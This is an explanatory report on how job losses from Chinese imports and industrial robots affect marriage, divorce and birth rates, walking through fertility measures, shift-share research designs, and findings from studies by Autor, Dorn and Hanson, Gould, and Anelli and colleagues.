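# How automation and the loss of work affect marriage and birth rates

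## How effects on marriage and births are measured

Labour-market obsolescence is a lasting loss of demand for a kind of work or skill. Unlike in ordinary unemployment, the old job does not come back. Imports and industrial robots have made much factory work obsolete in recent decades. Economists and demographers have studied the affected places to find out whether people there marry less, divorce more, have fewer children, or have them later or outside marriage. Artificial intelligence now raises the same question for office work.

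Nearly all the evidence is statistical and easy to misread. A birth rate can fall even if women end up having as many children as their mothers did, and the share of people who are married can fall even if people marry as early as before.

### Counting births

The number of births in a place depends on how many women live there, so researchers use the general fertility rate, which is the number of births in a year per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44. Hamilton, Osterman and Gregory (2026) report in *Births* that the rate in the United States was 53.1 in 2025, 1% lower than the year before.

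The fertility rate divides births by the number of women, so it depends on population estimates. In 2024 the number of American births rose by 1%, and the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), the federal agency that compiles the figures, first announced that the rate had also risen by 1%. NCHS's *Final U.S. Birth Data Show a 1% Fertility Rate Decrease* (2025) reported a decrease instead, because new population estimates had changed the number of women while the count of births had barely changed. The problem can be worse in a single town. If young women move away after a factory closes, births there drop even when the women who stay have as many children as before.

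The general rate also depends on the ages of those women. The total fertility rate removes this effect. It is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through one year's birth rates at every age. Hamilton and colleagues give these 2025 rates, in births per 1,000 women: 0.1 at ages 10–14, 11.7 at 15–19, 52.2 at 20–24, 85.6 at 25–29, 96.2 at 30–34, 55.1 at 35–39, 12.8 at 40–44 and 1.1 above that. They add up to 314.8. A woman spends five years in each age group, so the total fertility rate is five times that, or 1,574 births per 1,000 women, about 1.57 each. The same calculation for 2024 gives 1,599.5, which Osterman, Hamilton and colleagues list in *Births* as a record low for that year.

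A population needs a fertility rate of about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself without immigration, and most rich countries are far below that. The European Union's rate was 1.34 in 2024, the lowest since the series began in 2001 (Eurostat, 2026, *Record-low fertility, with differences across EU regions*). In 2025, the rate was 1.26 in Canada (Alberga, 2026, *StatCan says fertility rate remains at the all-time low*) and 1.14 in Japan (Xinhua, *Japan births, fertility rate hit record lows in 2025*).

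### Births delayed and births forgone

Completed fertility is the average number of children a group of women has had by the end of their childbearing years. It counts the births these women actually had, whereas a rate based on a single year's births assumes conditions that no woman experiences for her whole life. But completed fertility can't be measured until the childbearing years are over, so the figure for women born in 2000 won't be available until the 2040s.

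The total fertility rate can differ widely from the number of children women have over their lifetimes. In a hypothetical country, every woman has one child at 26 and another at 30, so the total fertility rate is 2. Women born in 2000 or later then start having each child one year later. Women born in 1999 have their first child in 2025 and women born in 2000 have theirs in 2027, so there are no first births in 2026 and the rate falls to 1. It falls to 1 again in 2030, when there are no second births, even though every woman still has two children.

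In a second version, nobody postpones a birth, but the women born in 2000 never have what would have been their first child and have only the one at 30.

| Year | Total fertility rate if women born from 2000 on wait a year | Total fertility rate if women born in 2000 skip one child |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2 | 2 |
| 2026 | 1 | 1 |
| 2027–2029 | 2 | 2 |
| 2030 | 1 | 2 |
| 2031 onwards | 2 | 2 |

The birth rates in the two columns are identical for four years after the change. When they first differ, the rate is lower in the country where women only postpone births and eventually have as many children as before. A study that counts births two or three years after a factory closes can't tell whether women are postponing births or will have fewer children. It has to follow the women into their forties, or at least show whether births at older ages later make up the gap. Some postponed births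 never happen, because couples separate and conceiving gets harder with age.

In practice, postponement is gradual. If the average age at birth rises by a tenth of a year every year, births are spread over more time, and the total fertility rate is about 10% below the number of children women will eventually have. *On the quantum and tempo of fertility* (Bongaarts and Feeney, 1998) corrects for this by dividing the rate for each birth order (first births, second births and so on) by one minus the yearly rise in the mean age at those births. For the United States, the corrected rate was very close to two children per woman throughout the previous 25 years, while the uncorrected rate was mostly lower.

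Their correction assumes that fertility changes mainly because conditions in a given year affect women of all ages, and much less because generations differ. Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, instead attribute the long decline to "shifting priorities" across generations. If they are right, the corrected rate is a poorer guide to how many children today's young women will have.

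The Vienna Institute of Demography's datasheet (VID 2026) lists a total fertility rate of 1.34 for the European Union in 2024, a timing-corrected rate of 1.54 for 2022, and a completed fertility of 1.63 for women born in 1984. The three figures for the United States are 1.60, 1.95 and 2.12. Delayed births cannot be assumed to explain the whole gap between the measures, because the figures cover different years and generations, and the EU's uncorrected rate fell by 0.19 between 2019 and 2024.

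American birth rates by age also leave it unclear whether women are postponing births or forgoing them. Between 2024 and 2025 the rate at ages 20–24 fell by 6%, which Brady Hamilton of the NCHS called "noteworthy" in NPR's *U.S. birth rate drops to record low* (2026), while the rate at ages 30–34 rose from 93.7 to 96.2 births per 1,000 women. That looks like postponement, and some of it surely is. But the two rates describe different women, so births among women now in their early thirties don't guarantee that women now in their early twenties will have as many at that age.

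### Being married and getting married

Marriage statistics are easy to misread because some studies measure the share of people who are married, while others measure the rate at which people marry or divorce in a year. The rate can change quickly, but the share changes slowly because it reflects decades of weddings and divorces.

Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, 750 of them married, and ignore deaths and moves. Each year 6% of the unmarried marry and 2% of the married divorce. That is 15 people in each case, so the married share stays at 75%. If the marriage rate then halves to 3%, the married share falls to 74.25% after one year, a change most surveys would miss. It falls to about 69% after ten years and eventually settles at 60%.

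If the marriage rate had held steady and the divorce rate had doubled to 4%, the share of married people would also have settled at 60%. So a fall in that share alone isn't enough to tell whether a shock kept people from marrying or broke up existing couples. Divorce counts can also mislead. In the town where the marriage rate halved, the number of people divorcing each year eventually drops from 15 to 12 because fewer people are married, though each marriage is as likely to end in divorce as before. Postponement also affects these measures. In *The quantum and tempo of life-cycle events*, Bongaarts and Feeney treat marriage as subject to the same timing distortion as births.

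Marital and nonmarital fertility, meaning births to married and to unmarried women, can be measured against the number of women in each group or against all women. Suppose that half of 1,000 women are married, and that in a year the married women have 50 births and the unmarried women 15. If 100 fewer women marry and they have children at the unmarried women's rate, the married women have 40 births and the unmarried women 18. Measured against each group, the rates stay at 100 births per 1,000 married women and 30 per 1,000 unmarried women. Measured against all women, marital births fall from 50 to 40 per 1,000, nonmarital births rise from 15 to 18, and the total falls from 65 to 58. Only the second method shows that the decline in marriage reduced births, so this report uses it unless a study does otherwise. Official American figures often use the first. For example, Osterman and colleagues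 report 35.5 births per 1,000 unmarried women in 2024, when unmarried mothers had 39.5% of all babies.

As for where marriage stands, Kearney and Levine find that marriage rates at given ages have fallen from one generation to the next.

### Why unemployment and births make a poor comparison

Comparing unemployment rates with birth rates is not enough to show whether lost work reduces births, because too many other things vary with them. A region with high unemployment may also have cheap housing, a younger population or fewer graduates, each of which affects births independently. Causation can also run the other way, because a mother who leaves her job to look after a baby changes the employment figures. Comparisons over time are no better, because the American total fertility rate has fallen by 23% since 2008, through both good and bad labour markets.

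Unemployment is also the wrong measure of obsolescence. It counts people who are looking for work, so a man who stops looking after his trade disappears is no longer counted, and the rate may recover even if the jobs do not. It also combines short layoffs with permanent job losses, and men with women, though a man's lost wage and a woman's lost wage may well push births in opposite directions.

### Two towns, two industries

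Researchers look for losses of work that local families did nothing to cause. They usually use a shift-share measure, which estimates the shock to each place by weighting national industry changes by the place's earlier industry mix. In *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments*, Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2024) trace the method back at least to the 1970s and estimate that about one in eight instruments in US National Bureau of Economic Research working papers is now called shift-share.

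Weldon and Marlow are two invented towns with 10,000 workers each. Before any robots are installed, Weldon has 3,000 people making cars and 1,000 processing food, while Marlow has 500 making cars and 2,000 processing food. Everyone else works in shops, schools and hospitals. Over the next decade, car makers across the country add 20 robots per 1,000 workers, and food processors add 2.

Multiply each industry's national rise by its share of local jobs, and add up:

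- Weldon: 0.30 × 20 + 0.10 × 2 = 6.2
- Marlow: 0.05 × 20 + 0.20 × 2 = 1.4

A town's robot exposure is the number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers it would be expected to have given its past mix of industries. The rise in exposure for town *i* is *z*ᵢ = Σₖ *s*ᵢₖ*g*ₖ, where *s*ᵢₖ is industry *k*'s share of local jobs and *g*ₖ is the national change in robots per 1,000 workers in that industry.

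Researchers deliberately don't count the robots in Weldon itself. Employers there might have bought robots because young people were leaving, which would make the robots a result of the town's troubles. The job shares also date from before the robots arrived, so the robots can't have altered them.

Suppose the share of women aged 25 to 39 who are married falls by 5.0 percentage points in Weldon and by 2.6 in Marlow. Weldon had 4.8 more robots per 1,000 workers and a fall 2.4 points larger, so each extra robot per 1,000 workers goes with an additional fall of half a point. Real studies make this comparison with a regression across many places. In the United States these are usually commuting zones, groups of counties that each form one local labour market. Because the method compares harder-hit places with less-hit ones, it leaves out any effect they all share, which limits what the comparison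 can show about a whole country.

Studies of trade use the same method with import penetration (the share of a product's domestic market supplied by imports) or a similar measure in place of robots. The best-known example is the 2013 study of Chinese imports by David Autor and colleagues.

### Instrumental variables

The regression would still overstate the effect of robots if American car makers bought them because they were losing customers. Falling sales would reduce jobs in Weldon, and perhaps marriages, even without robots, but the regression would attribute the entire decline to robots.

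An instrumental variable is an outside source of variation used to separate cause from correlation. Here it could be robot adoption by the same industries in Europe. An American firm's bad year doesn't lead European car makers to buy robots, so their purchases reflect what the machines can do and what they cost. If European car makers added 16 robots per 1,000 workers and food processors added 4, Weldon's score on the instrument is 0.30 × 16 + 0.10 × 4 = 5.2, and Marlow's is 1.6. The first stage of the estimate predicts each place's American exposure from its European score, and the second relates the change in marriage to that predicted exposure alone. The estimate can change a lot with hundreds of places, but with two towns it stays at half a point because a line always fits two points exactly.

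For the instrument to work, European adoption must track American adoption closely enough to predict it, and it must be linked to marriages in Weldon only through American adoption. Researchers can check the first condition in the data, but they have to argue for the second. A worldwide slump in car sales, for example, would violate it because the slump would affect both European robot purchases and Weldon's jobs. Autor and colleagues faced the same problem in studying trade, and used the growth of Chinese imports in eight other high-income countries as their instrument.

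### What can go wrong

In the example, cars account for the entire gap in exposure between the towns, since food processing gives Marlow slightly more exposure than Weldon. The study in effect compares a car town with a town that makes few cars, so the estimate also picks up the effects of anything else that happened to car towns in that decade, such as a strike or a rise in petrol prices. Borusyak and colleagues recommend reporting an "effective number" of shifts, which is one divided by the sum of the squared industry weights. Ten industries with equal weights count as ten, but eleven industries count as only about 1.2 if one has 90% of the weight and the others have 1% each. A study with those weights makes little more than one comparison, however many towns it covers.

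Places may also have been on different paths already. Weldon has 40% of its workers in these two industries and Marlow 25%, and factory towns were declining for many reasons besides robots. To account for this, researchers can hold the total manufacturing share constant, which means comparing Weldon with a town that has the same share of factory workers but employs most of them in food processing. They also check whether places with high exposure later were already losing marriages faster in the years before. Faster earlier losses would cast serious doubt on the design. Finding none is reassuring, though a town's path can still change for some other reason in the same decade the robots arrive.

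Borusyak and colleagues argue that a town's industry mix is "generic" because it measures exposure to robots and also to imports, energy prices and anything else that affects industries unevenly. They note that the best-known studies of Chinese imports and of robots use essentially the same local job shares for two different shocks. It is therefore not believable that towns with different mixes would have followed the same path without the shock being studied. Such studies have to rely instead on national changes in each industry's robot use or imports, and they need many industries where that growth is as good as random with respect to everything else going on in the towns where those industries cluster.

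Two towns that make cars suffer the same shocks even if they are a thousand miles apart, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. Standard formulas that treat them as independent can make a result look far more certain than it is. Corrected methods have been in common use only since about 2019, so the margins of error in older studies may be too narrow.

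## Import competition and men's earnings relative to women's

Imports from China eliminated many American factory jobs between 1990 and 2014, and affected some towns far more than others. Economists have used those differences to test whether marriage and birth rates fall when men lose good jobs. Two well-known theories predict that they will. The economist Gary Becker thought men's earnings relative to women's were what mattered, while the sociologist William Julius Wilson stressed how many men have secure work.

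### Becker's gains from specialisation

Becker argued in 1973 that people gain from marrying partly because a couple can divide its work. When one partner does more paid work and the other does more at home, together they have more than they would have had apart, and the difference is the gain from specialisation.

Suppose an unmarried person has to spend a quarter of their time on home tasks such as cooking and cleaning. A man who could earn $40,000 a year without home tasks then earns $30,000, and a woman who could earn $30,000 earns $22,500, for a total of $52,500. If they marry and she takes on his home tasks as well as her own, he earns the full $40,000. She spends half her time on home tasks and earns $15,000. Together they earn $55,000, which is $2,500 more than they earned when single.

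In general, if *t* is the share of time that home tasks take, *m* is what he could earn and *f* is what she could earn, the gain is

[*m* + (1 − 2*t*)*f*] − (1 − *t*)(*m* + *f*) = *t*(*m* − *f*)

So the gain depends on the difference between their earnings, and a pay cut can push it either way:

| Change | His full earnings | Her full earnings | Gain from marrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | $30,000 | $2,500 |
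| His pay falls by 10% | $36,000 | $30,000 | $1,500 |
| Her pay falls by 10% | $40,000 | $27,000 | $3,250 |
| Both fall by 10% | $36,000 | $27,000 | $2,250 |
| Both fall by $3,000 | $37,000 | $27,000 | $2,500 |

The formula leaves out everything else people marry for. It also assumes that the man earns more. If the woman earned more, the couple would gain by swapping roles, and a further cut to the man's pay would increase that gain. Young American men did earn more, so losing factory pay brought their earnings closer to women's. Becker's reasoning also applies to births, because a smaller gain from marrying means fewer couples in which one partner has time to raise children.

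### Wilson's shrinking pool of secure men

In books published in 1987 and 1996, Wilson traced the decline of marriage in poor Black neighbourhoods of American cities to the disappearance of blue-collar jobs. Men without steady work have low marriage-market value, meaning their economic prospects make them unattractive as partners. As their number grows, women have less reason to marry, and more children grow up with one parent.

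In a hypothetical neighbourhood of 100 men and 100 women, women will marry only men with secure jobs. If 80 men have such jobs, there can be at most 80 marriages. If a factory closes and 10 of those men lose their jobs, there can be at most 70, whatever women earn. If men and women both lose $3,000 a year, Becker's formula gives no change in the gain from marrying, while Wilson's argument implies fewer marriages because fewer men are secure. If only women lose pay, Becker's formula implies more marriages, but the number of secure men stays the same.

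### Separating men's industries from women's

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2019), in *When Work Disappears*, test these ideas by comparing changes across the 722 commuting zones of the US mainland over 1990–2000 and 2000–2014. The shock to each zone is its rise in Chinese import penetration, measured by a shift-share based on local job shares in 1990. Penetration in the average zone rose by 0.95 percentage points in the 1990s and by 1.15 points per decade in 2000–2014. A one-point "unit shock" is therefore about the average zone's increase over ten years.

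As in their 2013 study, the instrument uses Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, here combined with local job shares from 1980. They also held each zone's manufacturing share constant. Zones later hit by imports were not losing factory jobs faster than others in the 1980s, and were gaining them in the 1970s. This is reassuring about jobs, but it doesn't show that marriage rates were also on similar paths.

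Unlike earlier work on trade, the study split the shock by sex. Suppose a town has 10% of its jobs in furniture, where 80% of the workers are men, and 5% in clothing, where 20% are men, and that import penetration rises by 10 points in both industries. The whole shock is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5. The part that falls on men's jobs is 0.10 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.05 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.9, and the remaining 0.6 falls on women's jobs. Across the country, 60% of the actual rise fell on men's jobs.

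Places with a large shock to men's jobs usually had a large shock to women's jobs as well (correlation 0.80), so the estimates rely on places where the two differed. There were enough such places to separate the effects. A unit shock to male industries cut the share of young men in manufacturing by 2.6 percentage points and hardly affected women, while a unit shock to female industries cut the share of young women in manufacturing by the same amount.

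### What happened to young men

Among both men and women aged 18 to 39, an overall unit shock reduced the share with factory jobs by about 1 percentage point. Men's total employment fell by 1.5 points, compared with 0.9 for women, because men also lost jobs outside manufacturing. Some of these additional losses were probably in industries such as mining, which sell to manufacturers and employ mostly men.

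Factory jobs had also paid well. In slides for an earlier talk, also titled *When Work Disappears*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2018) estimated that men in manufacturing earned 19% more in 2000 than men of the same age, education and ethnicity who worked in other industries in the same commuting zone. The premium for women was 26%, mostly because women in manufacturing worked longer hours.

For each unit of shock, the gap between men's and women's annual earnings narrowed by $672 at the 25th percentile, $445 at the median and $847 at the 75th percentile. The loss relative to women was proportionally largest for low-paid men, who earned much less to start with. It came to 6% of men's 1990 earnings at the 20th percentile and 2% at the median.

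Autor and colleagues then looked for the wider damage that Wilson had described. Among people aged 18 to 25, the share who were neither working nor in school rose by 0.66 percentage points more for men than for women, because young women who lost work mostly enrolled in school and young men mostly did not. Deaths among people aged 20 to 39 also rose. Each unit of shock widened the gap between men's and women's death rates by 64 deaths per 100,000 people per decade. That gap averaged 936 over the period. Nearly all of the increase came from drug and alcohol poisoning, HIV and homicide, although the estimate for homicide was only marginally significant.

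Men's share of the young adult population also fell, by a quarter of a percentage point. Deaths explain only about 14% of that decline, and the rest could reflect men moving away, going to prison or becoming homeless.

### Marriage, births and children

The table lists the effects of a unit shock, overall and for male and female industries separately.

| Outcome | Overall shock | Shock to male industries | Shock to female industries | Level in 1990 |
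|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's median annual earnings minus women's | −$445 | −$2,945 | +$2,400 | $13,376 |
| Women aged 18–39 currently married (%) | −0.95 | −3.57 | +2.03 | 53.1 |
| Women aged 18–39 never married (%) | +1.16 | +4.23 | −2.32 | 34.8 |
| Births per 1,000 women aged 20–39 | −1.54 | −4.65 | +2.01 | 86.9 |
| Women aged 18–39 with children at home (%) | −0.66 | −1.79 | +0.62 | 53.2 |
| Mothers who are unmarried (%) | +0.52 | +3.28 | −2.62 | 24.0 |
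| Children in poor households (%) | +0.61 | +2.13 | −1.12 | 18.0 |

When import competition hit industries that mostly employed men, fewer women were married and fewer had babies. When it hit industries that mostly employed women, marriage and births both rose. Economic hardship alone can't explain this difference, since both kinds of shock hurt the local economy.

Marriage fell because fewer people married in the first place. The share of women who were divorced, separated or widowed fell slightly, by 0.21 percentage points, so divorce can't explain the lower married share. The share of young women living with an unmarried partner also fell, by 0.22 percentage points, so couples weren't simply living together instead of marrying.

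Marriage fell more than motherhood did. For each unit of shock, the share of women who had never married rose by 1.16 percentage points, but the share with children at home fell by only 0.66. A larger share of mothers were therefore unmarried, and more children were poor, even though fewer were being born. The unmarried share of mothers can rise without any increase in the number of births to unmarried women.

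The effects of male-industry shocks on marriage and births are the firmest of these results, at more than five times their standard errors. The rise in births after female-industry shocks is 2.3 times its standard error, and the overall rise in unmarried motherhood is 1.7 times. The effects of female-industry shocks on child poverty and on the share of women with children are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The margins of error account for links between places in the same state but not between distant towns with the same industries, so the weaker results might not hold after correcting for this.

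The study also doesn't follow individual women over time, so some of the drop in marriages and births may be delay.

Because shocks to men's and women's jobs have opposite effects on marriage, the outcome for a town depends on whose jobs disappear. Taking the estimates at face value, a shock lowers the share of women who are married only if more than about 36% of it falls on men's jobs (2.03 ÷ (3.57 + 2.03)). In the United States, 60% of the shock fell on men's jobs. In Peru, the lasting job losses from Chinese imports were among less-educated women, as Mansour, Medina and Velásquez (2023) found in *When Women's Work Disappears*.

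### Why the evidence does not decide between Becker and Wilson

Becker's formula predicts these opposite effects. If only the number of secure men mattered, marriage should not have risen when women lost work. Autor and colleagues nevertheless do not choose between the theories, because the trade shocks lowered young men's earnings both in absolute terms and relative to women's. Either change could have reduced marriage, the first by leaving fewer men secure and the second by reducing the gain from specialisation.

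Shocks to women's industries do not fully isolate the effect of relative earnings, because they also raised some men's earnings. Shen (2026), in *Men's Labor-Market Decline and the Rising Correlation between Spouses' Earnings*, reused the split between male and female industries and found that shocks to female industries raised average earnings by about 5% among the middle third of men and 6% among the top third. Men may therefore have become better partners in absolute terms as well as relative to women, which would raise marriage on Wilson's account too. Births might also have risen because children had a lower opportunity cost for women with no good job to give up.

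A clean test would need a shock that cut men's and women's pay by the same amount, or one that cut women's pay without helping men. Becker's and Wilson's ideas are also closer than they look in the toy examples, since in both, women marry less because they gain less from marriage.

Shen adds evidence on married couples. For each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker in male industries, men's median earnings fell by 11% and women's barely changed. Mothers married to men in the top third of earners then worked 121 more hours a year, and those married to men in the middle third worked 79 more. Mothers married to men in the bottom third worked 12 more, which is not statistically different from zero, although those men had lost the most, about 20% of their earnings.

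Shen argues that better-off families can manage a second job because the wives have more education and work experience and the couple can pay for childcare. If so, marriage still works as insurance for couples with resources but offers little protection to the couples who need it most, and neither the formula nor the head count of secure men reflects this. But the data are snapshots of whoever is married at the time, and the same shocks changed who married, so some of the difference between the groups could come from low-earning men dropping out of marriage.

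### Black and white Americans

Wilson wrote about Black Americans, but the trade study pools young adults of all races because its samples are too small to analyse Black residents separately by commuting zone. Autor and colleagues repeated the analysis for non-Hispanic white people alone, and the results for employment, earnings, women's marital status and child poverty held up.

Gould (2021), in *Torn Apart?*, analysed the two groups separately, in metropolitan areas from 1960 to 2010. The period includes the three decades before the surge in Chinese imports, when much of the decline in marriage took place. Gould related changes in marriage in each area to changes in the share of its men who worked in manufacturing, so the estimates combine the effects of imports, machines and factories moving away. Gould checked the results with a shift-share instrument.

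The link is strong for Black Americans. A fall of 15 percentage points in the share of Black men with factory jobs raises the share of Black men who have never married by 4.7 points, the share of Black women who have never married by 5.6 points, and the rate of single motherhood by 3.5 points. Gould uses 15 points to represent the decline over the whole period, but that is roughly the fall from the 1980 peak of 25% to 10% in 2010. The share was 21% in 1960, so the fall from then was 11 points, which would make the effects on marriage about 3.4 points for men and 4.1 for women. Instrumental-variable estimates are similar.

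The effect on marriage is much less clear for white Americans. Over the whole period, Gould's main estimate for white men is almost exactly zero, and the estimate with the instrument has the opposite sign. The main estimates show a fall in marriage only when the data start in 1990. In those data, a 10-point fall in manufacturing goes with a 1.3-point rise in the share of white men who have never married, but the estimate with the instrument doesn't confirm this. Single motherhood among white women rose more consistently.

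This is hard to reconcile with the trade study's finding that marriage also fell among white women. The difference may be partly due to timing, since the trade study begins in 1990. Age may also matter, because the trade study covers women aged 18 to 39, while Gould's covers women aged 25 to 45, and a shock that mostly delays marriage would show up more among younger women.

One possible reason Black marriage responded more strongly is that factory work was worth more to Black men. In 1970 it paid them 15.7% more than retail work did, after adjusting for age and education, compared with 9.9% more for white men. Black Americans also had less schooling on average, and Gould finds that in both groups the decline of manufacturing widened the marriage gap between people with more and less education. A shortage of men with steady work may also have given those who had it less reason to commit,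 because they had more women to choose from.

The gap between Black and white men in the share who had never married grew from 3.5 percentage points in 1960 to 19.4 in 2010. Gould estimates that manufacturing accounts for 4.9 points of that increase, or a little under a third. Most of the evidence comes from before 1990, and when the data start in that year, the main estimate of the effect on the gap is about zero.

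Gould's results on pay slightly favour Wilson's explanation. The 15-point fall in manufacturing cut full-time wages by about 15% for Black men and about 14% for Black women. Men's wages therefore barely fell relative to women's among full-time workers, yet marriage declined markedly. But Black men's employment rate also fell by 5.9 points, with no robust fall for Black women, so men's overall position did worsen relative to women's.

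### How much of the decline in marriage imports explain

Chinese import penetration rose by about 2.6 percentage points between 1990 and 2014. Autor and colleagues multiply that rise by the estimated effect of a one-point increase and calculate that imports lowered the share of young women who were married by 2.4 points. The share actually fell by 16.7 points, so by these estimates about six-sevenths of the decline had other causes. Imports account for a much larger share of the fall in young men's employment, 3.9 of 7.2 points.

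The same arithmetic for births gives a fall of about 1.6 per 1,000 women per decade, more than the actual fall of 1.45. Imports were surely not the only thing holding births down over those 24 years. Either something else was pushing births up, or scaling local differences up to the whole country exaggerates the effect.

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, raises the second objection in *You Autor Know* (2025). If cheaper goods made families everywhere better off and helped some of them marry, for example, a comparison between places would not show that effect. Without Chinese imports, automation or imports from other poor countries might have eliminated many of the same jobs.

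Later work has also lowered the estimated job losses. According to AEI, *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2022) put the effect on manufacturing employment 55% below the 2013 trade study's figure. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues lowered the estimate by 23% to 58% by correcting industry codes and using years with better data on employers. De Chaisemartin and Lei (2021) used a method that allows imports to affect some places more than others, and found no statistically significant effect. Two of their three estimates were positive, but all three were imprecise.

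All of these figures are for factory jobs, and most concern the 2013 study. The 2019 study measured imports differently, and its measure gives much larger estimates of job losses, nearly three times as large in one comparison. When Robert Feenstra and colleagues re-estimated the losses using the newer measure and the corrections by Borusyak and colleagues, the estimate still fell by half.

AEI argues that its criticisms mostly apply to marriage and the other family outcomes too, but it offers no new estimates for them. If the effect on marriage also shrank by half, imports would explain about 1.2 points of the 16.7-point fall. Even if every estimate were halved, marriage would still fall when imports hurt men's industries and rise when they hurt women's. Shen's results are consistent with that contrast but do not confirm it independently, because they come from the same import shocks in the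 same places.

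## Industrial robots in the United States

Robots have replaced American factory workers since the 1990s, mostly in different industries from those that lost work to Chinese imports. An industrial robot works automatically and can be reprogrammed for several tasks, such as welding, painting or packing. Looms and lifts don't count because they do only one job. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) reports that the number of robots in the United States and western Europe grew fourfold between 1993 and 2007. The car industry used 38% of them and electronics 15%.

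Robots mostly do work that men used to do. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) ranks occupations by their exposure to robotics, and the most exposed occupations have few women. There is no sign that total births fell where robots spread, though robots might be expected to reduce marriage and births if imports did so by hurting men's industries. Births within marriage fell, but births outside marriage rose.

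### Job losses before 2007

Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 commuting zones between 1990 and 2007, using European robot adoption as an instrument for US adoption. One more robot per 1,000 workers, about what the country added between 1993 and 2007, lowered the share of a zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, compared with a zone with no new robots. About six jobs were lost for each new robot. Some of those jobs were in construction, shops and personal services, because people in the area had less to spend.

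A robot in one zone also makes goods cheaper in others and earns profits for owners who live elsewhere. When Acemoglu and Restrepo included these gains in an economic model, the estimated national loss fell to 0.2 percentage points of employment and 0.42% of wages, or 3.3 jobs per robot. Zones that later had many robots had followed similar trends to other zones between 1970 and 1990, and accounting for Chinese imports barely changed the results. Men's employment suffered more than women's, according to Fitzgerald (2017), in *This is the impact robots are having in jobs in the US*, a summary of an earlier version of the study.

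### How the study of families works

The main evidence on families starts in 2005, when that period was nearly over. *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility* (Anelli, Giuntella and Stella, 2024) uses the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large yearly survey, to follow 741 commuting zones from 2005 to 2016. The detailed figures below come from the 2021 working paper of the same title, dated the month the journal accepted the study. The published summary reports the same pattern.

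For each outcome, such as the share of people aged 16 to 50 who are married, they estimated this equation for zone *c* in year *t*:

outcome(*c*, *t*) = *β* × robot exposure(*c*, *t* − 2) + *λ* × controls(*c*, *t*) + zone effect(*c*) + year effect(*t*) + error

The zone effect accounts for fixed traits of a place, such as its religion or climate, and the year effect accounts for whatever happened to the whole country that year. *β* then measures whether families changed more in the zones where exposure grew more. The controls are the share of women and the share of people under 25.

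The exposure measure uses each zone's 1990 job shares. The equation lags exposure by two years because the survey asks women whether they had a baby in the previous year. A baby reported in early 2010 was born in 2009 and may have been conceived in 2008, so the equation pairs it with exposure in 2008. The instrument uses robot adoption in nine European countries and each zone's 1970 job shares.

Anelli and colleagues report every result as the effect of one standard deviation of exposure, which is 1.90 robots per 1,000 workers. The national average rose by only 1.1 over the period, from 1.3 to 2.4, so the effect of a typical increase would be a little under 60% of each figure below.

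### Men lost pay rather than jobs

With 1.9 more robots per 1,000 workers, men's income fell by 5.8%, or about $1,600 (the average was $28,320). Women's income fell by 1.6%, a change not statistically different from zero. The share of women in the labour force (working or looking for work) rose by 1.8 percentage points, while men's did not change. Employment rose by 3.7 points for women and 3.2 for men.

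Robots in this period were associated with more jobs and lower incomes for men. Anelli and colleagues suggest that robots cut well-paid factory jobs but made firms more productive, which created service jobs with lower pay and slower career progress. Service jobs also suit men and women more equally than factory jobs did. They take this explanation from earlier research on Germany and do not test it directly.

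Other studies also found that robots reduced employment at first and increased it later. Chung and Lee (2023), in *The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs*, found this pattern by splitting 2005–2016 into five-year intervals. According to a University of Notre Dame summary, they traced the reversal mainly to the car industry. Altindag, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance*, found that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.19 percentage points in 2004–2007, made no clear difference in 2007–2010, and raised the share by 0.14 points in 2010–2013 and 0.20 in 2013–2016.

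The size of the gain is much less certain. Over 2004–2016 as a whole, Altindag and colleagues estimate that each extra robot per 1,000 workers raised men's employment by 0.18 points and left women's unchanged. Dividing the family study's results by 1.9 gives 1.7 points per robot for men, roughly ten times as much, and 1.9 for women. The difference in age ranges (18 to 64 against 16 to 50) is very unlikely to explain this gap.

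The newer study also casts some doubt on the idea that robots improved young women's position. At ages 18 to 34, when many people marry and have children, women's employment fell by 0.21 points per robot, a marginally significant result, and men's rose by a statistically insignificant 0.14. But Altindag and colleagues measured employment, not pay, and the family study's argument rests mainly on the fall in men's pay.

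### Births moved from married to unmarried mothers

The table gives the main results for an increase of 1.9 robots per 1,000 workers. For both kinds of birth, the denominator is all women aged 16 to 50.

| Outcome | Average (%) | Change in percentage points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who are married | 41.2 | −0.4 (not significant) | −1% |
| People who are divorced | 9.8 | +0.9 | +9% |
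| People living with an unmarried partner | 3.9 | +0.4 | +10% |
| Women who had a baby in the past year | 5.9 | 0.0 (not significant) | none |
| Women who had a baby and are married | 3.3 | −0.4 | −12% |
| Women who had a baby and are unmarried | 1.9 | +0.3 | +15% |

In a typical zone, 59 of every 1,000 women had a baby in the past year. More robots meant about 4 fewer married mothers and 3 more unmarried ones, and the estimated change in the total was almost exactly zero. Married and unmarried mothers account for only 52 of the 59, so these figures probably leave out some women, perhaps those who are separated or divorced.

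The decline in marriage explains only part of the shift. When Anelli and colleagues analyzed married and unmarried women separately, they found 9 fewer births per 1,000 married women, from an average of 75, and 10 more per 1,000 unmarried women, from an average of 49. The increase came almost entirely from mothers who were not living with a partner. Births to cohabiting women did not change, even though more couples were cohabiting.

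It is therefore wrong to cite this study as evidence that robots lowered the American birth rate. It is easy to make this mistake from a headline such as *Robots good for gender equity, not so good for stability/fertility of marriage* (2021), though the university press release beneath it says that overall fertility did not change. The evidence on marriage can also be overstated. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists lower marriage among the effects of robots, but the estimated fall is small and could easily be due to chance.

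The study also does not rule out an effect of robots on total births. The margin of error runs from about 4 fewer to 4 more births per 1,000 women, or roughly 7% either way. This design could therefore miss a fall of 3% or 4%, which would be important to a demographer.

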